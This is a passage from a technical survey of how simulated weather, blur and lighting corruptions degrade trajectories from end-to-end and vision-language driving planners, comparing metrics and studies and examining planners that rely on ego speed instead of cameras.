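Fu and colleagues drew six plans per scene from their planner, DriveBase+, and found that plans close to each other can score very differently. In one scene, the best and worst plans were never more than 46 centimetres apart, but two of the six scored about 87 and the other four scored zero because they left the drivable area. In 153 of the 12,146 test scenes, the best and worst plans differed by at least 50 points, and in 143 of those they stayed within a metre of each other.

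A two-point drop in average PDMS can mean that every plan became slightly slower, or that about one plan in 45 went from a good score to zero. The separate terms show which happened, so a corruption study should report them too.

### Closed-loop driving score

For closed-loop drives, Bench2Drive uses CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction and averages the result over all routes. With CARLA's standard penalties, hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6 and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. A car that completes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light gets a score of 42.

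Other simulators use other formulas. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) uses the HD-Score, which multiplies route completion by an average of step-by-step scores for collisions, drivable area, time to collision and comfort. UniAD's HD-Score of 32.0 isn't comparable with a driving score of 32 on Bench2Drive, even though both scales run from 0 to 100.

### Comparing the same scenes

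Some scenes are much harder than others, and this variation can be larger than the effect of a corruption. Researchers therefore compare each corrupted run with the clean run of the same scene, then average the differences. The same method works for comparing two planners.

Fu and colleagues estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw 136 drives at random, allowing repeats, from the 136 recorded drives in the test set, then recalculate the result. They do this 5,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They draw whole drives because neighbouring frames are too similar to count as independent evidence.

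DriveBase+ scores 91.27 on clean data, with an interval from 90.51 to 92.02. The best earlier planner, ReCogDrive-8B, scores 90.91. Although that score falls inside DriveBase+'s interval, the paired difference of 0.36 points has an interval from 0.13 to 0.60, which excludes zero. Most of the uncertainty in the separate scores comes from how hard the drives are, which affects both planners, so pairing removes it.

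#### The noise floor

Planners that sample their output can produce different plans from identical images. Guo and Song therefore ran AutoVLA twice on 688 clean scenes. Its collision rate was 16.1% in the first run and 16.0% in the second. Three scenes had a collision only in the first run, and two only in the second. Only a change clearly larger than this noise floor can be attributed to a corruption.

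Fu and colleagues ran each model six times and measured a noise floor of 0.06 to 0.18 points in PDMS. Some papers report the best of several sampled plans, chosen using the ground-truth score, which a car on the road doesn't have. With six samples, this raised the score of most of the models Fu and colleagues tested by 0.90 to 1.34 points, which is more than the gap between many competing planners.

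#### The exact McNemar test

When each scene either has a collision or doesn't, only the scenes whose outcome changes carry information about the corruption. With Guo and Song's simulated dirty patch over the nearest hazard, 39 scenes gained a collision and 6 lost one. If the patch had no effect, each of these 45 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven:

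p = 2 · P(6 or fewer heads in 45 tosses) ≈ 0.0000005

Simulated rain added a collision in 30 scenes and removed one in 27. The collision rate rose by only 0.4 points (p = 0.79), so there is no evidence that rain made AutoVLA less safe overall. But rain clearly altered the plans, since the outcome changed in 57 scenes, compared with 5 in the clean rerun. The collision rate changed little because the added and removed collisions nearly cancelled out.

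RoboDriveBench publishes only average rates, so nobody can run this test on its results without the output for each frame.

### Recovery rate

Studies of remedies often report how much of the damage a method undoes. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* defines the recovery rate as

RR = (M_corrupted − M_adapted) / (M_corrupted − M_clean) · 100%

where M is any of the measures above and "adapted" means the result with the remedy. Under severe image noise, UniAD's L2 error rises from 0.94 to 1.38 metres, and the remedy lowers it to 1.25. It removes 0.13 of the 0.44 metres of damage, so the recovery rate is about 30%. A negative rate means that the remedy made things worse.

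The recovery rate has the same weakness as MCC, because it divides by a number that can be very small. In the same noise test, the error of a planner called CoIRL-AD rises only from 0.63 to 0.65 metres. The remedy removes almost all of that two-centimetre increase, which gives a recovery rate of 95%. For ST-P3, it removes 69 centimetres, but the recovery rate is 34%. The average over six planners is 36.4%, but without CoIRL-AD it would be 24.7%.

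### What each measure can detect

The table shows how the three open-loop measures would respond to four changes a corruption might make to a plan that was safe on clean data. The collision rate covers three seconds, and PDMS covers four.

| Change to the plan | L2 error | Collision rate | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down sensibly in fog | Rises, perhaps by metres | Unchanged | Loses some progress |
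| Passes a cyclist at 0.3 m instead of 1.3 m | Rises by up to 1 m | Unchanged | Probably unchanged |
| Crosses the road edge by 10 cm | Rises slightly | Unchanged | Falls to 0 |
| Would hit a stopped car after 4.5 s | May rise slightly | Unchanged | Probably loses the TTC term |

L2 error changes whenever the trajectory does, but it doesn't show whether the new trajectory is more cautious or more dangerous. Collision rate doesn't count near misses. PDMS covers more kinds of danger, but a large fall may come from a shift of a few centimetres. None of the three shows whether the planner would have corrected its mistake in the next frame.

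The last row of the table describes a common case. In Guo and Song's clean runs, 96.3% of AutoVLA's collisions began more than three seconds into the plan, typically because the planner kept its speed towards a car that the human driver had stopped behind. Covering the hazard raised the collision rate by 4.8 points over five seconds but by only 0.4 points over the first three, so an evaluation over the usual three-second nuScenes horizon would have missed almost all of the effect.

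## How far trajectories degrade under each corruption

Most published measurements of how much corrupted camera images degrade planned trajectories come from four experiments. They use different planners, corruption methods, severity levels and metrics. Three of them test UniAD, so its results are the best way to check whether the experiments agree.

### Noise, blur, weather and digital distortion

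*RobustE2E* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early benchmark of complete planners on ImageNet-C-style corruptions. It tested two planners on these corruptions, UniAD and ST-P3, both running open-loop on the nuScenes validation set. The other two driving systems mentioned in its abstract, a car in the CARLA simulator and a small robot car, faced only adversarial attacks. The benchmark used 17 corruption types at five levels each. The published figures are averages over all levels within each of four categories: noise, blur, weather (fog, frost, snow and rain) and digital distortions, which include brightness.

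| Category | UniAD L2 | UniAD collisions | ST-P3 L2 | ST-P3 collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.08 m | 0.00% | 1.58 m | 0.09% |
| Noise | 1.30 m | 0.31% | 4.07 m | 4.12% |
| Blur | 1.30 m | 0.77% | 3.28 m | 1.67% |
| Weather | 1.32 m | 0.79% | 2.26 m | 0.31% |
| Digital distortions | 1.27 m | 0.24% | 2.50 m | 0.98% |

In *RobustE2E*, the average error added to the two planners, UniAD and ST-P3, is 1.35 metres for noise, 0.96 for blur, 0.55 for digital distortions and 0.46 for weather. These results don't support the paper's own ranking, which lists noise and weather as the most harmful categories, followed by blur and then digital distortions. UniAD's L2 errors for the four categories are within 6 centimetres of each other. For ST-P3, noise is clearly the worst category, and weather is the mildest on both measures.

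UniAD's collision rate of zero on clean data is also odd, since it was between 0.13% and 0.31% in other evaluations. The test may have used fewer frames or a more lenient collision check.

Corruption harmed UniAD's perception much more than its plans. Its tracking score, AMOTA, fell from 0.576 to between 0.093 and 0.197, a loss of at least 66%, while its L2 error rose by at most 22%. Blur damaged tracking the most, but weather damaged the planned path slightly more than blur did. Camera corruption also hurt the eight map-only networks in *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?*, which kept roughly 40% to 57% of their clean accuracy. A planner can miss many objects and lane lines and still propose a similar path, particularly on a straight road.

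UniAD was also more robust than ST-P3. Averaged over the four categories, corruption raised UniAD's L2 error by 20% and ST-P3's by 91%. The paper attributes this to UniAD's larger number of cooperating tasks, but the two networks also differ in size and internal design, so the comparison doesn't establish which difference mattered.

### Six conditions and four camera planners

RoboDriveBench reports results separately for each corruption, using 250 scenes and 5,689 frames per corruption. The nuScenes validation set has only 150 scenes, so the 250 are probably shorter clips. Liao and colleagues tested seven systems, three of which are versions of their own RoboDriveVLM. The other four use only cameras: UniAD and VAD, which have no language model, and DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, which have one. Each cell below gives the L2 error in metres and the collision rate in percent, averaged over the three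 severity levels.

| Condition | UniAD | VAD | DriveVLM | OpenEMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.66 / 0.13 | 0.72 / 0.22 | 0.69 / 0.29 | 0.95 / 0.58 |
| Darkness | 0.84 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.85 / 0.50 | 1.09 / 0.55 |
| Brightness | 0.82 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.32 | 0.81 / 0.45 | 1.08 / 0.53 |
| Snow | 1.05 / 0.69 | 1.11 / 0.89 | 0.86 / 0.49 | 1.10 / 0.58 |
| Fog | 0.81 / 0.56 | 0.75 / 0.30 | 0.81 / 0.44 | 1.08 / 0.57 |
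| Rain | 0.91 / 0.59 | 0.81 / 0.53 | 0.77 / 0.46 | 1.09 / 0.57 |
| Motion | 1.18 / 1.18 | 0.96 / 0.62 | 0.77 / 0.38 | 1.09 / 0.54 |

Motion corruption harms UniAD most, although the identical values of 1.18 may be a copying error. Snow harms VAD most, quadrupling its collision rate, while fog and brightness changes barely affect its path. DriveVLM's L2 errors differ by at most 9 centimetres.

DriveVLM's averages don't show how much its results vary between levels. Its error under easy brightness is 0.68 metres, slightly below the clean value, but rises to 0.92 metres under hard brightness, the same as under hard snow. Its collision rate under hard brightness is 0.57%, the highest of all its 18 weather, lighting and motion settings. Brightness can therefore appear either harmless or the most dangerous condition for DriveVLM, depending on whether a test uses only the easy level or only the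 hard one.

#### Are language-based planners more robust?

Liao and colleagues conclude, mainly from collision rates, that planners with a language model withstand sensor corruption better. Averaged over the six conditions, corruption raises the collision rate by 0.52 percentage points for UniAD, 0.30 for VAD and 0.16 for DriveVLM, and lowers it slightly for OpenEMMA. They also note that the language-based planners' L2 errors and collision rates under corruption stay within about twice their clean values, while UniAD's collision rate rises to about nine times its clean value.

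They describe the ninefold rise as an effect of extreme weather, but it happens under motion corruption. The L2 errors of UniAD and VAD also stay below twice their clean values in every condition. VAD's average increase of 0.14 metres is almost the same as DriveVLM's 0.12.

Comparing VAD and DriveVLM directly is more informative because their clean L2 errors differ by only 3 centimetres. VAD has the lower L2 error and collision rate in fog, brightness and darkness, while DriveVLM is better on both measures in snow, rain and motion. This even split is evidence against a general advantage for language models.

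The experiment also can't isolate the effect of language. Liao and colleagues rebuilt DriveVLM because its code was not public, and rebuilt OpenEMMA so that both use the same base model, LLaVA-Interleave. They fine-tuned each on about 30,000 nuScenes samples. The original DriveVLM used a different base model and additional driving data, so it might well behave differently in fog.

The planners also receive different inputs. DriveVLM receives the car's path over the past two seconds and four front-camera images. OpenEMMA receives five seconds of past speed and curvature and a single front image. For UniAD and VAD, the paper lists only cameras. The sensor corruptions leave both motion histories intact, and a planner that receives its recent speed and direction can continue along the same path with little usable image data. To test the effect of language, researchers would need to give the same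 history to a planner without a language model, or remove that history from DriveVLM.

OpenEMMA's error increases by a smaller proportion than UniAD's in fog, rain, brightness and darkness, but UniAD is still more accurate in those conditions because its error in each stays below OpenEMMA's clean error of 0.95 metres.

Liao and colleagues also suggest that DriveVLM and OpenEMMA did worse than RoboDriveVLM because both write out several steps of reasoning before planning, and mistakes could accumulate from one step to the next. But nuScenes has no reference answers for the early steps, so the researchers fine-tuned only the final planning step, and poor training of the early steps could also explain the weakness. And the camera-only RoboDriveVLM, which plans without such steps, lost a larger share of its L2 accuracy than DriveVLM in five of the six conditions, although its collision rate grew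 by a smaller factor in five of the six.

#### OpenEMMA's constant error

OpenEMMA's error rises from 0.95 metres on clean data to between 1.07 and 1.11 metres in every condition at every severity level. The error is 1.09 metres in both easy and hard darkness, and it falls slightly as fog thickens, from 1.09 to 1.08 to 1.07. It would be strange for 18 settings to harm a planner almost equally, especially when some barely change the image.

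OpenEMMA's error was again between 1.06 and 1.10 metres when Liao and colleagues kept the images clean and changed only the text prompt, for instance by adding spelling errors or a passenger's remarks. This makes it unlikely that the errors are similar because any unfamiliar texture makes OpenEMMA stop using the image and rely on its motion history. Such a switch would make its output nearly the same in light drizzle and thick fog, but clean images would not trigger it.

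The simplest explanation is that the clean run differed from all the others in something besides the images, such as the model weights, the prompt or the evaluation code. The right baseline would then be about 1.08 metres, and the images would have almost no effect on OpenEMMA's accuracy. Its collision rate is consistent with this, staying between 0.49% and 0.60% in every test, clean or corrupted. Rerunning the clean images with the code used for the corrupted ones would show whether this explanation is correct. Until someone does, the 14% to 16% increases reported for OpenEMMA are not a reliable measure of how much the corruptions degrade its trajectories.

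### Fog, snow and brightness at the strongest setting

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* tests an adaptation method and also reports how six planners performed without it. The planners ran with their released weights on nuScenes images to which the imagecorruptions package had applied level 5 fog, snow or brightness. Each cell again gives L2 error in metres and collision rate in percent.

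| Planner | Clean | Fog | Snow | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 / 1.61 | 5.77 / 5.38 | 7.69 / 6.58 | 4.06 / 2.42 |
| UniAD | 0.94 / 0.29 | 1.03 / 0.32 | 1.18 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.33 |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 / 0.07 | 0.63 / 0.12 | 0.97 / 0.44 | 0.60 / 0.12 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 / 0.08 | 0.62 / 0.12 | 1.03 / 0.40 | 0.75 / 0.20 |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 / 0.18 | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 0.26 |
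| SparseDrive | – | 0.63 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.49 | 0.82 / 0.20 |

SparseDrive has no clean entry because its published clean score uses a different averaging rule. Its three scores under corruption can still be compared with each other.

Snow causes the highest collision rate for all six planners and the highest L2 error for five. It adds 0.39 metres to DistillDrive's error and 0.46 to DiffusionDrive's, while fog adds 0.05 to each. Snow affects the later part of UniAD's path. Its error three seconds ahead rises from 1.51 metres on clean images to 2.00 in snow, while its error one second ahead stays at 0.44.

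CoIRL-AD shows why L2 error alone is a poor guide to collision risk. In snow, its L2 error rises by a centimetre while its collision rate almost triples. In fog, at one second, its collision rate rises from 0.06% to 0.30%, while its average L2 error grows only from 0.29 to 0.30 metres. A few bad plans are enough to cause this, since moving 0.24% of plans 2 metres off course would raise the average error by only half a centimetre.

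ST-P3 is by far the most fragile planner here, as it was in *RobustE2E*, but the two studies differ on which corruptions harm it most. In *RobustE2E*, noise harmed it most and weather least. Here, level 5 fog and snow both raise its error above the 5.29 metres it reaches under level 5 Gaussian noise. Part of the difference could come from averaging, since the weather figure in *RobustE2E* covers four effects at five strengths. However, ST-P3's error on clean data is 1.58 metres in one study and 3.28 in the other, so the evaluations must also differ in some more basic way.

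### Weather on NAVSIM

Fu and colleagues tested driving VLAs on all 12,146 scenes of NAVSIM's test split. Their code applies each corruption at a single strength to every camera image a planner reads, before any resizing. Dimming halves the brightness, the ordinary blur has a radius of 4 pixels, and the motion blur is horizontal and 15 pixels long. The table gives PDMS for six released models. The versions of ReCogDrive, Qwen-Drive and NoRD in the table were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards plans that score well.

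| Condition | ReCogDrive-2B | WAM-Flow | AutoVLA | Qwen-Drive | NoRD | OneVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.7 | 90.4 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 85.8 | 88.9 |
| Fog | 88.2 | 82.6 | 59.2 | 89.0 | 79.9 | 86.2 |
| Snow | 84.9 | 78.3 | 56.9 | 88.7 | 80.0 | 86.1 |
| Rain | 88.6 | 84.8 | 79.8 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 87.6 |
| Overexposure | 90.1 | 88.6 | 86.0 | 90.3 | 84.7 | 88.4 |
| Dimming | 90.2 | 88.0 | 80.4 | 89.9 | 84.1 | 88.2 |
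| Blur | 87.3 | 88.2 | 84.2 | 88.2 | 83.8 | 87.0 |
| Motion blur | 88.0 | 88.6 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 84.5 | 88.5 |

AutoVLA and Qwen-Drive score only a point apart on clean images, but in snow AutoVLA loses 32.6 points and Qwen-Drive loses 1.8. In fog, AutoVLA loses a third of its usual score. Qwen-Drive loses more under heavy JPEG compression (4.0 points) than in any weather.

#### Why AutoVLA falls so far

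AutoVLA takes 12 images as input, whereas ReCogDrive and WAM-Flow take a single front image. All the images were corrupted, so no planner had a clean frame to use. Fu and colleagues describe their corruptions, apart from noise, as deterministic. If this means that every frame gets the same pattern of snowflakes, the repetition may have degraded AutoVLA's trajectories further by making it misjudge its own motion or that of other cars. Adding snow to only the latest frame could test this guess.

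How a planner produces its output also affects how much corruption degrades it. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues took a planner derived from ReCogDrive and replaced only its final stage, which generates paths by diffusion, with one that picks from a fixed vocabulary of actions. The clean score fell from 86.8 to 73.4, and blur lowered the score by 23.3 more points than before. AutoVLA also picks from a fixed vocabulary, but ordinary blur lowers its score by only 5.3 points, so its output method doesn't explain its 30-point losses in fog and snow.

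#### Clean and corrupted rankings

To see whether the best planners on clean images remain the best in bad conditions, Fu and colleagues ranked 11 models and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. For every pair of models, one checks whether the corruption reverses their order:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's tau measures how closely the models' ranking under a corruption matches their ranking on clean data. It is the number of model pairs that keep their order minus the number that switch, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Snow reverses 17 of the 55 pairs formed by the eleven models, so its tau is (38 − 17)/55, or 0.38. Tau is 0.60 for rain, 0.64 for fog, 0.82 for motion blur and dimming, and 0.85 for overexposure. Clean scores therefore predict the models' ranking fairly well under lighting changes but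 poorly in snow.

AutoVLA, which falls from sixth place to last in snow, accounts for five of the 17 reversals, and WAM-Flow accounts for another four. In the other eight, a version of Qwen-Drive or OneVL overtakes ReCogDrive or DriveBase, which Fu and colleagues built on ReCogDrive. Without AutoVLA, tau would be 0.47 instead of 0.38. The 11 models also belong to only six families, so tau could change a lot with a different group.

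### Which corruption does the most damage

The next table gives the median damage in the three studies that report corruptions separately. The RoboDriveBench column covers UniAD, VAD and DriveVLM, but not OpenEMMA, because its baseline is doubtful. The level 5 column covers the five planners with a matching clean score. The NAVSIM column covers the six models in the previous table.

| Corruption | RoboDriveBench, L2 added | Level 5 on nuScenes, L2 added | NAVSIM, PDMS lost |
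|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.39 m | 0.39 m | 5.8 |
| Fog | 0.12 m | 0.05 m | 4.3 |
| Rain | 0.09 m | – | 1.7 |
| Motion | 0.24 m | – | 1.8 |
| Darkness | 0.16 m | – | 1.2 |
| Brightness | 0.12 m | 0.04 m | 0.8 |

Snow ranks first in all three columns, even though the studies share few planners and use two different scores, so it is the best-supported candidate for the most damaging of these corruptions. However, all three studies used an artificial overlay whose bright specks may disrupt a network in ways that real snowflakes don't. There are also clear exceptions, such as the camera-only RoboDriveVLM, which degraded less under snow than under any other corruption.

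The effect of fog differs between studies. On nuScenes, fog adds only a few centimetres to the error of most planners, but on NAVSIM it is the second most harmful condition, and NoRD even loses slightly more in fog than in snow. One possible reason is that NAVSIM leaves out easy scenes, while a nuScenes planner can often just continue straight ahead. That may be enough to keep its L2 error low in fog.

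Rain has a moderate effect in both studies that report it. It lowers Qwen-Drive's score by half a point, WAM-Flow's by 5.5 points and AutoVLA's by 9.7. The nuScenes results range from 0.08 metres for DriveVLM to 0.25 for UniAD.

Changes in brightness usually do the least harm. Halving the brightness lowers the scores of most NAVSIM models by less than 2 points. Hard darkness and hard brightness in RoboDriveBench do more harm, as DriveVLM's results show.

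The effect of motion corruption varies more between planners than its median shows. In RoboDriveBench it adds 0.52 metres to UniAD's error and 0.24 to VAD's, but only 0.08 to DriveVLM's. The use of zoom blur to simulate motion may explain the difference. Zoom blur mixes in enlarged copies of the image, which shift objects outwards. UniAD and VAD use the known geometry of each camera to place image features on a map of the ground, so they may place the shifted objects in the wrong spot. DriveVLM doesn't calculate positions this way. The horizontal blur on NAVSIM is short for a full-size camera image, and it lowers the scores of the six models by at most 4.4 points.

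### Recipe, planner and score

Differences in corruption strength explain some of the disagreement. Both recent studies tested Gaussian noise on NAVSIM. Fu and colleagues found that it lowered the six models' scores by 0.4 to 2.5 points, while *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* reports losses of 1.0 to 13.5 points for seven other planners. Fu and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of about 0.10 on the 0 to 1 brightness scale, while level 5 in ImageNet-C is 0.38, which is nearly four times as strong and would be expected to cause larger losses.

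For UniAD, how the snow was generated explains much less of the difference between studies. RoboDriveBench takes its snow from imgaug, which wraps the same package that the level 5 study used. Yet UniAD's error grows by 59% on average over levels 1, 3 and 5 in RoboDriveBench and by only 26% in the level 5 study, although a test that includes weaker snow should show less damage. The averaging rule for L2 makes this harder to explain, because RoboDriveBench probably uses the rule that gives more weight to early positions, and snow left the one-second error unchanged in the level 5 study.

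The two papers' fog results disagree in a similar way. RoboDriveBench's three fog levels leave an average of 23% of the image contrast, close to the 25% that level 5 fog leaves without the added grey layer. Under RoboDriveBench's fog, UniAD's error grows by 23% and its collision rate quadruples. Under the level 5 fog, its error grows by 10% and its collision rate hardly changes. The cause could be the model weights, the selection of frames or the image size at which the code adds the corruption, but neither paper gives enough detail to tell. These differences between laboratories are larger than many of the differences between planners that the papers discuss.

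The choice of planner matters at least as much as the choice of corruption. On NAVSIM, the median loss ranges from 0.8 points for overexposure to 5.8 for snow. In fog, with the same recipe and scenes, losses range from 1.5 points for Qwen-Drive to 30.3 for AutoVLA. ReCogDrive-8B, which has a larger language model than ReCogDrive-2B, loses half as much under ordinary blur (1.7 points against 3.4), but both lose 5.8 in snow.

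The ranking of corruptions can also depend on the metric. Of the three level 5 corruptions tested on CoIRL-AD, brightness gives the highest L2 error but the lowest collision rate. In darkness, VAD's L2 error rises by 7% while its collision rate doubles. Level 5 noise adds 0.20 metres to DiffusionDrive's L2 error on nuScenes and lowers its PDMS on NAVSIM by 9.9 points. An increase that looks small in metres can therefore accompany a serious loss of safety, though the two datasets differ in scenes and planning horizons.

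Collision rates become unreliable when the test set is small. The level 5 study also ran SparseDrive, trained only on Boston data, on Singapore scenes with intense interaction between road users, which make up less than 5% of that city's test data. Its collision rate was 1.15% on clean images, 1.40% in snow, 0.51% in fog and 0.19% in excess brightness. The lower rates are much more likely to come from a handful of frames that happened to change in the planner's favour than from any real improvement in its driving.

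## Robust planners and planners that ignore their cameras

A small degradation can mean either that a planner is robust to bad images or that it hardly uses images. A planner with no camera input would propose the same trajectory in fog as in clear air. Its L2 error and collision rate wouldn't change, so its MCL2 and MCC would both be a perfect 100% under every RoboDriveBench corruption.

The usual argument for robustness has this form:

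1. The corruption removed information from the images.
2. The planned trajectory barely changed.
3. Therefore the planner copes well without that information.

The conclusion follows only if the planner was using the information that the corruption removed. A planner that works out its trajectory from the car's speed and the route command loses nothing it uses when fog obscures the camera images. The test scenes must also require that information. On an empty straight road, a planner that uses its cameras well and one that ignores them will both continue straight ahead in any weather.

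Researchers can test both conditions by removing all the images, giving the planner a false speed, or hiding only the road user that the plan should respond to.

### Planning without sensors

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* presents a network, known as AD-MLP, that receives no camera or LiDAR data. Its input is 21 numbers: the car's position and heading in the past four frames, its velocity and acceleration, and the route command. Two hidden layers turn these into six future positions and headings. The network has about 283,000 parameters, roughly a ten-thousandth as many as AutoVLA.

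AD-MLP's L2 error on nuScenes is 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for a version of VAD that receives both camera images and the ego state. AD-MLP's collision rate is slightly higher, at 0.19% against 0.14%, but according to the paper the difference is only two or three samples out of 4,819. The table shows how AD-MLP's result improves as it receives more of its inputs.

| Inputs | L2 error | Collision rate |
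|---|---|---|
| Past trajectory | 0.97 m | 0.49% |
| + acceleration | 0.49 m | 0.30% |
| + velocity | 0.35 m | 0.23% |
| + route command | 0.29 m | 0.19% |

Speed and acceleration predict so much of a car's future path because a car can't change its motion abruptly. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and accelerating at 0.5 metres per second squared will be about 32 metres further on after three seconds if nothing changes. Images can improve on this estimate only when something changes, such as when the driver is about to brake.

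Two of AD-MLP's inputs also contain hints that a planner on the road wouldn't have. The route command comes from the human's actual future path, and is "left" or "right" if the car moves more than 2 metres to that side within three seconds. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that the past trajectory comes from the human driver too. They trained a similar network, Ego-MLP, without the past trajectory, and it still did about as well as VAD, with an L2 error of 0.35 metres against VAD's 0.37 and, under their own collision check, a collision rate of 0.37% against 0.33%.

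Planners that use only motion data do less well on a measure that depends on the shape of the road. Li and colleagues counted how often planned paths hit a road boundary, and found rates of 2.93% for Ego-MLP and 1.72% for UniAD. A rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed had a rate of 8.62%, although its L2 error was a respectable 0.83 metres. The AD-MLP paper calls its network an "impractical toy", but the network shows that a low L2 error on nuScenes is no evidence that a planner uses its sensors.

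A planner with cameras can learn to behave much like these networks. If speed already explains most of the human driver's path, the planner can reduce its training error quickly without learning much from the images. This dependence on the car's own motion is called the ego-state shortcut. Li and colleagues built a simple camera planner with and without the ego state in its final stage. The version with the ego state learned much faster, but its bird's-eye features were most active around and behind the car, while those of the other version concentrated on the area ahead.

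### Blank images and false speeds

Li and colleagues changed VAD's image and speed inputs separately to see how much it depends on each. They used the version that receives the ego state in its final planning stage. The table gives detection results as the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which runs from 0 to 100 here.

| Change | L2 error | Collision rate | Road boundary hit | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
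| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 |
| Glare | 0.44 m | 0.26% | 2.63% | 41.7 |
| Fog | 0.45 m | 0.30% | 2.78% | 34.3 |
| Snow | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 2.82% | 36.1 |
| Rain | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% | 29.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0.0 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 45.5 |
| Speed × 1.5 | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% | 45.5 |

Snow adds 8 centimetres to VAD's L2 error, and removing the images completely adds only 9. Measured by L2 error, snow therefore removes nearly all the benefit VAD gets from its images. Without the blank-image row for comparison, the small increase in error and the almost unchanged collision rate in snow would make VAD look robust.

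The results are more favourable on the safety measures. Blank images raise the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54%, but none of the weather effects raises it. Snow causes about 28% as many extra boundary hits as blank images do. VAD therefore gets some useful information from its cameras, and much of it remains usable in the simulated weather.

VAD follows a false speed reading almost completely, even when its images are clean and its detector works normally. With the speed set to zero, it planned to stay nearly still, and its L2 error was 6.16 metres, roughly the distance the human drove, averaged over the scored times. With the speed halved, the error was 52% as large. The planned distance seems to have shrunk in proportion to the speed reading, with little correction from the images.

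The shortcut may also affect tests that appear to use only cameras. The released versions of UniAD and VAD use the ego state to build the bird's-eye view, before the planning stage. Li and colleagues measured L2 errors of 0.66 and 0.72 metres for these versions, and Liao and colleagues report the same errors on clean data in RoboDriveBench. Both planners therefore probably received the ego state there too, although the RoboDriveBench paper lists only cameras as their inputs. When the ego state is removed from both stages, the errors rise to 1.03 and 1.25 metres.

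How a planner receives its ego state may affect its error as much as the corruption does. Snow added 0.39 metres to VAD's error in RoboDriveBench, but only 0.08 metres in another test, which used a version of VAD that receives the ego state in its final stage. Fog had the opposite pattern, adding 0.03 metres in RoboDriveBench and 0.08 metres in the other test. The two tests also made their snow and fog differently, so isolating the effect of the ego state would require running both versions of VAD on the same images.

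Vision-language models that answer questions about driving show a similar dependence. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) gave models a speed for the ego vehicle and asked about its current and future speed. A correct value usually helped, but a false one pushed their scores below random guessing, so they weren't reliably checking it against the images. When the models estimated another vehicle's speed, their answers followed the ego speed more closely than that vehicle's actual speed. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, 2026) found that, with no image at all, some models still confidently recommended a driving action and others refused inconsistently.

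### Detecting a hazard without braking for it

A planner can encode a hazard in its features and still make little use of that information. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* with Alpamayo-1.5, a driving VLA from the same family as Alpamayo R1. They rendered pairs of scenes in CARLA that were identical except for a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead. A linear classifier using only the planner's visual features could tell almost perfectly which scenes contained the obstacle, yet 58.1% of the planned trajectories ran into it.

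The researchers then removed one input at a time on 120 clips of real driving and measured how far the plan moved. Removing the car's motion history changed the planned distance along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. The ratio was about 12 on another 120 clips with roadworks, dense crowds and other unusual events. The difference mostly disappeared for sideways movement. Alpamayo-1.5 therefore relies on its cameras much more for steering than for speed, and a single L2 error can't show this because it combines the two directions.

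The model's written reasoning is no better evidence of what controls the plan. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped car from lengthwise to broadside, the share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. So a planner whose explanation mentions a pedestrian in fog may not plan to stop for them.

Recordings of ordinary driving rarely reveal such a failure. Cercola and colleagues also selected 273 moments from real drives when a stationary object was ahead. Only 2.5% of the plans overlapped the object, because most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb and the planner didn't need to brake for them.

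### A planner that depends on its images

BridgeAD behaves very differently from VAD. Zhang, Song and colleagues (*Bridging Past and Future*, 2025) built it without an ego-state input to avoid the shortcut that Li and colleagues had described. It uses six cameras and stores its own predictions and plans from the past three frames.

Blank images raise BridgeAD's L2 error from 0.59 to 2.76 metres and its collision rate from 0.09% to 1.83%. With only the front camera working, the figures are 0.68 metres and 0.22%, so the front view provides most of what the planner needs on nuScenes. These results show that not every planner can do well on nuScenes without camera input.

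They don't measure how much BridgeAD uses its images to find other road users, though. With blank images, it does much worse than the rule of driving straight ahead, whose L2 error is 0.83 metres. The rule is given the car's speed, but BridgeAD has to estimate it from the images. Blanking the cameras therefore removes its speed estimate along with its view of the road. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues could give BridgeAD the correct speed while keeping the images blank.

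A planner that depends strongly on images is not necessarily robust either. The published test includes no fog or snow, and BridgeAD might be more fragile than VAD in both.

Leaving out the ego state isn't clearly the best design for a real car either, because a car normally has a reliable speed measurement. Fu and colleagues retrained a diffusion planner without the ego state for NAVSIM. Its score on clean data fell by 0.63 points, and the drop caused by blur grew by 0.61 points. In that planner, the ego state supplemented the images and made the plans more robust. The ego state becomes a problem when a planner uses it instead of the images in situations that require both.

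### Visual reliance

Fu and colleagues measure how much a planner's score depends on its cameras by replacing every image with uniform grey:

R = PDMS_clean − PDMS_grey

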